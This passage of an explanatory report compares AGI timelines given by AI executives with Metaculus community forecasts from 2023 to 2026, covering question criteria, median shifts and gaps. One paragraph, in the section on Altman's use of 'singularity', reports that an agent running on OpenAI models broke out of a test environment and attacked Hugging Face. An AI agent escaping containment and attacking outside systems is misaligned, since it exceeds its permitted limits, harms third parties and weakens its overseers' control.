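# AI executives' AGI dates compared with Metaculus community forecasts, 2023–2026

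## What Metaculus asks about AGI and how its median dates moved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Since 2023, the heads of five companies have repeatedly said in public when they expect it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Over the same years, the forecasting site Metaculus has published a running median date for each of two precisely worded versions of AGI. The executives' dates have tended to be earlier than the median for the harder version.

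An executive usually gives a date in an interview or essay, using their own definition of AGI. On Metaculus, forecasters assign probabilities to a question whose wording is already set. Metaculus also keeps pages that compare public figures' predictions with its community's forecasts.

### Who forecasts, and how the median comes about

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Anyone can sign up and forecast. Nobody stakes money, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. People compete for medals, places on yearly leaderboards and some tournament prizes, and the scoring system is meant to reward them for stating what they believe.

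On a question about a date, each forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible dates. Metaculus combines everyone's latest forecasts into one, numbering them from oldest to newest and weighting the nth in proportion to e^√n, so newer forecasts count more. It excludes bots by default. The community median is the date by which the combined forecast's cumulative probability reaches 50%, and the middle range runs from the date it reaches 25% to the date it reaches 75%.

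With 1,900 standing forecasts, roughly the number of people who have forecast on the harder question, the newest sixty or so carry half of the total weight. About 44 new or revised forecasts (the square root of 1,900) are enough to shift the result substantially. Metaculus also withdraws stale forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime, but the harder question runs from 2020 to 2199, so this takes almost 18 years. Because of the weighting, the median mostly follows recently active forecasters and can move a long way even when most of the 1,900 forecasts stay the same.

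Metaculus has a good record on ordinary questions. On those that resolved in 2021, its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.108, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. According to Metaculus, the community forecast placed in the 99.5th percentile of the blog Astral Codex Ten's yearly forecasting contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. Most of those questions resolve within months, though, and neither AGI question has resolved yet, so the forecasts on them can't be scored.

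### The weak question

The weak question, Question 3479, is the older of the two. Its title is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A user named Anthony wrote it, and it opened on 18 January 2020. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, "weakly general" roughly means able to do what a typical college graduate finds easy. The question uses four tests as a proxy for that ability.

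The system must reliably pass a text-based Turing test at the standard set for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. In a Turing test, judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. The system must also score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big". It must reach the 75th percentile of human candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten past SAT papers in its training data. Finally, it must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

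One system has to do all four tasks, and this requirement seems to keep the question open. Leading language models easily handle the pronouns and the school mathematics, and specialised programs explored Montezuma's Revenge years ago. A trader who bet "no" in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, gave only two reasons, Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system rule. The limit on past SAT papers is also a problem, because developers train on enormous collections of web text whose contents outsiders can hardly check.

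### The strong question

Question 5121, the strong question, is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). It opened on 23 August 2020 and also has four tests, all harder:

- A two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio. The test is "adversarial": the organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to try to unmask the machine. One pass is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.
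- Assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system works on its own, through whatever robotic hardware it needs, and again one demonstration suffices.
- An average of at least 90% on a set of multiple-choice questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled across many fields of expertise.
- At least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks. Only the first program that the system submits for each problem counts, and it has to work completely.

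The question's criteria have loosened slightly. An older version, copied in Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, required 75% in every subject on the knowledge questions as well as 90% on average. The 75% requirement was gone by 15 March 2026, the date of the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

This question also requires a single system, not a bundle of separate programs. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on a knowledge question, for instance, or name the parts of the car while building it.

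Metaculus settles the question on whichever of these comes first: a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that an existing system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. Because a developer's statement can be enough, companies like the five in the comparison have some influence over when the question closes. The question resolves to the day the public first learns of the system and what it can do.

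A February 2025 analysis, summarised by Longterm Wiki, found AI close to passing the language tests but well short on robotics and coding. The coding finding is out of date. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, a career advice group focused on AI risk, describes models in early 2026 that often handle programming tasks of several hours. Leading models also score above 90% on the knowledge questions. The remaining requirements are the model car task and the long Turing test, and passing the Turing test depends as much on someone organising it as on a better model. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also identifies robotics as the lagging field, and the inclusion of a robotics task is one of critics' objections to using Metaculus as a yardstick.

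### How the medians moved

In 2020 Metaculus's median date for strong AGI was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. Most of the drop since then came in little more than a year. An article in The Decoder, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation on 18 July 2023, gives a median of October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year earlier. The Decoder said the shift was probably due to advances in language models. In between, the median was 2040 on 31 October 2022, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament. On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Leong (2023) reported in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the median was about ten years away, and wondered whether this was the fire alarm for AGI.

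| Date of reading | Weak median (middle range) | Strong median (middle range) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| By July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
| January 2025 | 11 December 2026 (September 2025 – October 2029) | – | Metaculus |
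| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 – May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
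| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) | Metaculus |
| Mid to late 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

The strong median ended 2024 close to where it had been in mid-2023. The two figures for early 2025, July 2031 and April 2030, are more than a year apart. The median may have dropped in the first weeks of the year, when excitement about OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 was at its height. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The size of the later increase depends on which figure is used. Forecasters had added more than three years to the April 2030 date by the end of October 2025, while 80,000 Hours counts an increase of about two and a half years, from July 2031 to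 November 2033.

80,000 Hours offers an explanation for why people in AI pushed their AGI dates back, and it probably applies to many Metaculus forecasters. Developers had trained the new models by trial and error on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. Many people had hoped that the skill would spread to messier work, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly did not. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models more time to think, which costs money on every question, and the world did not have enough chips to increase that time another hundredfold. Models impressed people in demonstrations far more than they changed workplaces, and they still did not learn on the job as a new employee does. The explanation's author was not confident that this reasoning was right, because AI companies had so often found something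 new to scale up when the previous method reached its limits.

Forecasters began to expect AGI sooner in February 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models on the same day. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks a set of well-known forecasters, found that all those who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The Metaculus median followed more slowly. It moved earlier to September 2032 by mid-March, but was back to February 2033 on 20 June. It then dropped by more than two years, to November 2030 and then to 15 April 2030, eleven days from where it had stood in February 2025. The number of people forecasting on the question stayed at roughly 1,900 throughout, so a few dozen regulars changing their minds, rather than an influx of new forecasters, could have caused the drop.

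Their reasons for that last move are harder to trace. Beside the strong question, Metaculus lists "key factors" that users propose and vote on. In the March 2026 copy at Longterm Wiki, a Chinese war over Taiwan had the most votes (84), ahead of strong American regulation of AI companies (52) and a collapse in AI funding (16). The list is a fair guide to what forecasters worry about, but a poor guide to whether they expect each factor to speed up or delay AGI, since it labels the Taiwan war as bringing AGI earlier. By December the list also included a November post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a title that puts an "intelligence explosion" (AI speeding up its own development) in 2027 after all.

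When the median returns to the same calendar date as before, forecasters' views have still changed, because the horizon, or the time from the forecast to the predicted date, is shorter. For the strong question, the horizon was about five years in February 2025, more than seven and a half in October 2025, and three years and four months in December 2026. Forecasters also became more certain. The middle range shrank from almost 17 years in October 2025 to eight and a half in the second half of 2026.

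The median for the weak question moved differently. In the roughly seventeen months between January 2025 and June 2026, it moved eighteen months later, so weak AGI stayed about two years away throughout. The 2023 median of January 2026 passed with the question still open. Only the latest median departs from this pattern, putting weak AGI about one year away.

### How to measure the gap

The gap is the community median date minus the date an executive named at about the same time, in years. A positive gap means the executive expected AGI sooner than the forecasters did.

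Suppose an executive had predicted in February 2025 that AGI would arrive on 1 January 2027. That date is 3.3 years earlier than that month's median for the strong question, 4 April 2030, but three weeks later than January's median for the weak question, 11 December 2026. The choice of question can therefore eliminate the gap, and it is seldom obvious which question fits, because executives rarely say whether their definition of AGI includes physical tasks such as assembling a model car.

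A smaller mismatch is that the dates may refer to different events. Metaculus forecasters are predicting when the public will learn of a system, as Leong pointed out, while a company head may be thinking of the day it first runs in the company's laboratory. That alone could account for a gap of some months.

The larger difficulty is that executives seldom attach a probability to their dates, while the Metaculus median is the date by which forecasters give AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The distribution around that median is wide and lopsided. In February 2025, the middle half of the distribution for the strong question ran from three and a half years before the median to eight years after it. The imaginary executive's date of January 2027 fell inside that range, and the forecasters gave him slightly more than a 25% chance of being right. If he meant that AGI could well arrive by then, he and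 the forecasters hardly disagreed, but if he meant that it was more likely than not, they were three years apart.

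## Musk and Amodei: forecasts that named a year

Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both named years close enough to check. One of Musk's years has already passed, and the forecast that Anthropic adopted comes due in the first half of 2027.

### Musk's dates

Musk usually forecasts when AI will surpass any one person and when it will surpass everyone combined. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" and would exceed all humans combined in five years. He reasoned that the hardware devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold a year and that there were many software breakthroughs as well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the remark at length in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026).

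By late 2024 Musk sounded more confident. He still expected AI to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and he was "100%" certain that it would surpass all humans combined by 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In 2025 he switched to the term "digital superintelligence", which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything. He said it might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure".

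Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of such forecasts, rates Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as missed.

On 31 August 2026 Musk posted on X that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at every digital task, meaning any task that doesn't involve "shaping atoms". Marcus sees this as Musk's 2024 forecast with a later date, and says he offered to bet a million dollars against both forecasts but got no reply. The new forecast also differed slightly in content, since it explicitly excluded physical work. Three weeks later Musk said AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, as Jin (2026) reported in *ИИ превзойдёт людей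 во всех областях к концу 2027 года*.

Musk also moved his date for AI surpassing all of humanity combined, from 2029 in the April 2024 remark to about 2031 in a July 2026 interview with The Economist. Népszava's *Elon Musk* describes the interview. The headline of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, omits the word "all", so a reader could easily mistake the forecast for a new and much later date for AI surpassing one person.

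The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 20 November Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with 17.4 million lines of verification code. Two days later, Musk stopped forecasting and wrote on X that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a forum post by srmanuel, *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026). The same day he also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software, so he may have been using such terms loosely.

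Musk later gave a definition, saying that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as superintelligence because no human had managed one (EconoTimes, *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test*, 7 December). Claude's proof satisfies that definition, but this test is far easier than his 2025 one because it requires only a single result in a single field.

The table pairs each forecast with the closest Metaculus medians. Each gap uses the latest date Musk allowed, and a negative gap means the Metaculus forecasters expected their version of AGI before that date.

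| Musk's statement | Latest date he allowed | Strong median (gap in years) | Weak median (gap in years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and late 2024 | end of 2025 | July 2031 (5.5) | December 2026 (0.9) |
| During 2025 | end of 2026 | April 2030 to June 2033 (3.3 to 6.5) | December 2026 to October 2027 (about 0 to 0.8) |
| 31 August 2026 | end of 2027 | November 2030 (2.9) | September 2027 (−0.3) |
| September 2026 | end of 2028 | November 2030 (1.9) | September 2027 (−1.3) |
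| 22 November 2026 | already here | April 2030 (3.4) | September 2027 (0.8) |

Between 2024 and August 2026, the gap between Musk's forecast and the Metaculus forecast on the strong question shrank by 2.6 years. Musk moved his date two years later, and the forecasters moved theirs 0.6 years earlier. The strong question includes the model car task, so it doesn't fully match Musk's August forecast, which excluded anything that involves shaping atoms. The weak question fits worse, because it sets the bar at a college graduate's level and Musk was talking about superhuman work.

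### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei prefers "powerful AI" to AGI, and he defined it in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late-2025 analysis by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quotes the main parts:

- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
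- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It requires much more intellectual ability than either Metaculus question, but unlike the strong AGI question, it doesn't require the system to assemble a model car. A forecaster could therefore expect powerful AI before strong AGI if they think robotics is the main obstacle, or years afterwards if they think Nobel-level research is harder.

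The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a scenario closer to what Amodei means. By about 2030, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. The experts gave this scenario a 23% chance, according to Gizmodo.

### Amodei's dates

In his 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave a timeline of two to three years, or 2025 to 2026. Metaculus' median forecast that July was January 2026 for weak AGI, which was within his range, and October 2031 for strong AGI.

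"Machines of Loving Grace" was more cautious. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Because 2026 was an early possibility, it is fairer to compare it with the date by which Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving than with their median. In February 2025, that date was October 2026 for strong AGI, close to Amodei's.

Amodei had dropped his earlier caution by January 2025, when he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" "by 2026 or 2027". Elsewhere in 2025 he called a country of geniuses "quite likely" within two to three years, a range that extends into 2028.

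Anthropic made the forecast official in March 2025, in recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Greenblatt noticed that the company worded it differently in its blog post and in the submission. The blog post said "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and credited this to Amodei's essay, which had said only that it could come as early as 2026. The submission said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also said, without hedging, that powerful AI would be built before the administration's term ended in January 2029. Greenblatt took this to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by then.

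If "early 2027" runs to the end of June, Anthropic's date was 2.8 years earlier than the median on the strong question when the company made its recommendations. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. By then the forecasters were moving to later dates, and the gap was about six years when measured against the October median.

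### A gap that widened and closed

If the latest date in the Davos forecast is held fixed at the end of 2027, the comparison shows how much of a gap can come from Metaculus forecasters alone.

| Metaculus reading | Strong median | Gap to end of 2027 | Years left until Amodei's date | Years left until the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 2.3 years | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 5.4 years | 2.2 | 7.6 |
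| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 2.3 years | 1.1 | 3.4 |

Amodei's date did not change, but the gap between it and the Metaculus forecast more than doubled in under nine months, then shrank back to its original size. He would therefore have seemed far more out of line in October 2025 than in February 2025. The size of the first gap is also uncertain. It would be 3.5 years with the July 2031 median that 80,000 Hours gives for the start of 2025.

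The gap between the two forecasts grew relative to the time left before Amodei's date. In February 2025 the forecasters expected to wait 1.8 times as long as his date implied, and in December 2026 about three times as long. An extra 2.3 years is a larger disagreement when one side expects the event within thirteen months than when the event is five years off.

Amodei's date stayed more or less fixed through 2025. His confidence changed more than his years did, from "could" in the essay to "will" at Davos and back to "could" in Anthropic's submission. For 2026, the fixed date is an assumption. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which suggests that he still thought it was near. In a September interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called that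 growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down" and said he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. These comments don't seem to push his date back, but they don't reaffirm 2027 either.

### Greenblatt's test of the early-2027 forecast

To make Anthropic's forecast falsifiable, Greenblatt inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI should be able to run AI research and development with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific research of any given company in most relevant fields, and handle the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. By his test, the forecast has failed if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, since its wording ranged from "expect" to "could", and he invited correction if he had misread the company. Clark's confirmation,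 which came before the analysis, is the closest thing to a reply from Anthropic.

In March 2025, Amodei made one forecast that could be checked sooner, saying that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Taylor and AI Forecast Ledger both count the 90% forecast as wrong. Greenblatt agreed, with some reservations, but thought lines of code were a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude sped them up by only 20–40%, even though AI was probably writing most of the code they committed.

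He therefore worked out the missing milestones himself from *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI speeds up its own development. He judged that actual AI progress in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. The scenario reaches something like powerful AI 27 months after that. Anthropic's forecast left about 17 months, so he shortened the remaining steps to roughly 60% of their length.

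| Date | What should be true if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI fully, or almost fully, automates research engineering |
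| February 2027 | AI does the same for all AI research and development |

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was a trend, measured by the evaluation group METR, in the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. If the trend continued, by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks 50% of the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is well short of automating an engineer's job, and he thought tasks inside AI companies were messier than METR's. He also doubted that success in engineering would quickly lead to powerful AI. Making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only 70%, because much of the work isn't engineering. Even after engineering was fully automated, powerful AI could still be one to four years away.

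He took one objection fairly seriously. In eighteen months, AI had gone from barely able to do software engineering on its own to decent at it, so another eighteen months might be enough for it to do the whole job, whatever a short trend line suggested. Partly for this reason, he put a 15% chance on AI making engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026. His median forecast was a speed-up of about 1.75 times, which would make December 2026 look like the March 2026 row of the table.

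Actual progress seems to have fallen between the two. The models that 80,000 Hours described in early 2026 often handled programming tasks of several hours, not far short of the March milestone. Amodei said that AI was raising the productivity of research and development by 20–30% and that the effect was growing exponentially, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. His figure covers research and development as a whole, while the June milestone of "almost 3 times" covers engineers only. If a tenfold speed-up of engineers makes overall progress 70% faster, and smaller speed-ups scale in the same way, then 20–30% corresponds to engineers working roughly two to three times as fast. By this crude conversion, the June milestone is within reach.

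The December milestone appears to have been missed. The Korea Daily reports that in late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was still writing that AI automatically accelerating its own development could bring an avalanche of advances by 2027. Even in mathematics, where AI has made its most striking advances, people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Amodei gave proving unsolved theorems as one example of what powerful AI would do, and Claude has now proved one of the most famous. Greenblatt's test, however, is whether AI can do whole jobs and run whole research programmes.

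He had also said in advance that if the June milestones were met, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, and put his median at the start of 2031. That date is within nine months of the Metaculus median for strong AGI as it stood in December 2026.

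## Altman, Huang and Hassabis: forecasts that depend on the definition

Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Demis Hassabis have also put dates on AGI, but those dates mean little without the speaker's definition. Altman has used the word in several senses, sometimes within the same month. Huang has said that AGI is five years away and, under a different definition, that it is already here. Hassabis's definition is in some ways stricter than that of either Metaculus question.

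### Altman's forecasts up to early 2025

Since its 2018 charter, OpenAI has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This covers paid work, including manual work, so a system could pass all four tests of the weak question and still fall far short. The charter's definition could be harder or easier to meet than the strong question. Assembling one model car, as the strong question requires, is much less demanding than most manual jobs, but a system that did no manual work might still meet the charter's definition if desk work makes up more than half of the value of all work.

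In May 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI founders wrote on the company's blog that AI could conceivably exceed experts' skill in most fields within ten years. The end of that period, May 2033, was later than the Metaculus median for strong AGI, which was then October 2031. In a September 2024 essay, Altman wrote that superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away. Two to three thousand days would end between March 2030 and December 2032, so his possible date for superintelligence was roughly the same as the forecasters' date for AGI.

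He sounded more relaxed about AGI itself. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, he guessed that it would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and "matter much less". Alex Heath, writing for The Verge, took this as an attempt to lower expectations. Altman expected the world to go on mostly unchanged after AGI, and superintelligence to come much later. This is hard to reconcile with the charter's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms people at most paid work, unless employers are very slow to adopt it.

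Altman gave his clearest date in January 2025, when he said, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" (quoted in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*). The term ends on 20 January 2029, and "probably" implies a chance of more than 50%. The Metaculus median for strong AGI was two and a half years later than that, but it fell to April 2030 within weeks, which halved the gap. Forecasters expected weak AGI two years before Altman's deadline.

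That month he also wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Futurism noted that the traditional understanding was unclear, since OpenAI had used the charter's wording while Altman had also called AGI a "magic intelligence in the sky". Two weeks later he had to calm rumours on X that the company had secretly built AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

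Altman acknowledged the problem. OpenAI ranks AI systems on five levels, from chatbots to systems that can do the work of a whole organisation, and PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that each level would count as AGI to some people. By the loosest of these definitions, which includes chatbots, AGI arrived with ChatGPT in 2022.

### From AGI to an automated researcher

During 2025 Altman began to avoid the term "AGI", telling CNBC in August that it wasn't very useful. In September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people can't, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). The end of 2030 was two and a half years before the Metaculus median for strong AGI, but their views differed by more than that because Altman was nearly sure of his forecast, whereas the Metaculus forecasters gave strong AGI less than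 an even chance of arriving by then.

Asked during an October 2025 livestream when AGI would happen, Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process lasting several years. He instead gave a target of March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* describes this as a fully independent researcher. A system at the level of a research intern was due first, by September 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*.

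This target is easier to check than a date for AGI because it is defined by a job. It is also a company goal, so OpenAI can assign more staff and chips to it, or slow down. On 29 September 2026, Altman announced that the intern had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*). By Altman's own account, OpenAI met the first half of the target on time.

Altman's March 2028 target for an automated researcher was more than five years earlier than the Metaculus median for strong AGI when he announced it. By December 2026 the gap had shrunk to two years, entirely because forecasters had moved to earlier dates. An automated researcher could exist long before strong AGI, since it wouldn't need to assemble a model car, which Metaculus's definition of strong AGI requires.

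### "By the end of 2026"

Altman's language grew bolder in 2026, though not steadily. Early in the year he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days later that he had meant this spiritually and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a Verge item, quotes both remarks. Taken literally, the first remark put AGI almost eight years before the Metaculus median for strong AGI.

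Soon afterwards he suggested that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. This claim is about total capacity, so millions of copies of a system that falls short of AGI could make it true. In July he said that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

On 23 August he was more cautious in a podcast interview, which AI坐标 published in Chinese as *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026). When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected it to upend the software industry quickly. He now said he had misjudged the speed, because people kept buying from the same companies and working in the same way. His mistake was about how fast businesses would change, though, and it doesn't seem to have made him doubt how fast the models would improve.

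Three days later TIME published interviews with OpenAI's leaders in Heath (2026), *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. Altman now expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. The headline of 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) described this as the delivery of AGI in four months, which suggests a product rather than an internal system.

The weak median at the time was 3 September 2027, about eight months after the end of 2026, and the strong median was 8 November 2030, almost four years after the end of 2026. With the previous readings, from 20 June, the gaps would be a year and a half for the weak median and just over six years for the strong one.

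The end of 2026 fell inside the forecasters' middle range for weak AGI, so they gave it a 25% to 50% chance of arriving by then. Their middle range for strong AGI didn't begin until March 2028, so they gave it less than a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Someone who thought weak AGI quite possible by then could have found Altman's forecast only a little optimistic.

Much of the remaining eight-month gap could come from his word "internal", since Metaculus counts from the public announcement. If OpenAI finished a system in December and announced it the following June, the gap to the weak median would be only about two months. On the strong question, the same delay would still leave a gap of more than three years.

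His forecast also depends on what he is willing to call AGI, and his calling a system AGI wouldn't resolve either Metaculus question.

### The "AGI era" and the singularity

Eight days later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and came close to calling it AGI. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether Astra could herald AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

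He stopped short of a formal declaration. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman added that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Declaring AGI would once have had legal consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and without them the company could speak more freely. Siegler complained that his computer still couldn't arrange to get his mother home from the airport, and concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

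OpenAI's own statements that month fit the charter's definition of AGI poorly. Astra can work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, and earlier models helped to supervise its training. Yet less than four weeks after announcing the AGI era, Altman was celebrating a research intern, and the full researcher was still eighteen months away. A system could outperform people at most other kinds of work before it did so at research. But OpenAI presented no evidence at the release that Astra outperformed people at most paid work, which the charter's definition requires.

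Altman's use of "singularity" is looser still. The word usually refers to a point where AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow. In July 2026, after an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also includes an objection from Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who pointed out that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it and that OpenAI could shut it down.

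By 6 December, Altman was again placing the singularity in the future, saying on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). His company had earlier described the singularity as under way in July, then predicted AGI by December, then referred to the AGI era in September. In a 2025 essay, he had described the singularity as a gradual change that people would experience as routine. On that view, it has no specific date to check or to compare with a Metaculus median.

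Altman gave no date in December either, and said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029 (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He also called for limits on how far and how fast AI may improve itself. Those limits could delay OpenAI's automated researcher past his 2028 target.

| Altman or OpenAI | Date implied | Strong median (gap in years) | Weak median (gap in years) |
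|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023: AI conceivably beyond experts in most fields | May 2033 at the latest | October 2031 (−1.6) | January 2026 (−7.3) |
| September 2024: superintelligence possible | March 2030 to December 2032 | July 2031 (−1.4 to 1.3) | December 2026 (−6.0 to −3.3) |
| January 2025: AGI "probably" | 20 January 2029 at the latest | July 2031 (2.5) | December 2026 (−2.1) |
| September 2025: models that do what people can't | end of 2030 at the latest | June 2033 (2.5) | October 2027 (−3.2) |
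| October 2025: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | June 2033 (5.2) | October 2027 (−0.5) |
| August 2026: internal system he would call AGI | end of 2026 | November 2030 (3.9) | September 2027 (0.7) |
| September 2026: "AGI era" | already here | November 2030 (4.2) | September 2027 (1.0) |

### Huang's AGI: passing tests, then building a company

Huang's first forecast set the least demanding standard for AI. At the DealBook Summit in November 2023, he said AI would be fairly competitive with people within five years. He explained in March 2024 that this meant doing well on whatever tests people set, such as bar exams and medical exams. He said he couldn't give a date if AGI meant reproducing how the human mind works, because scientists don't agree on how the mind works and engineers need a defined goal.

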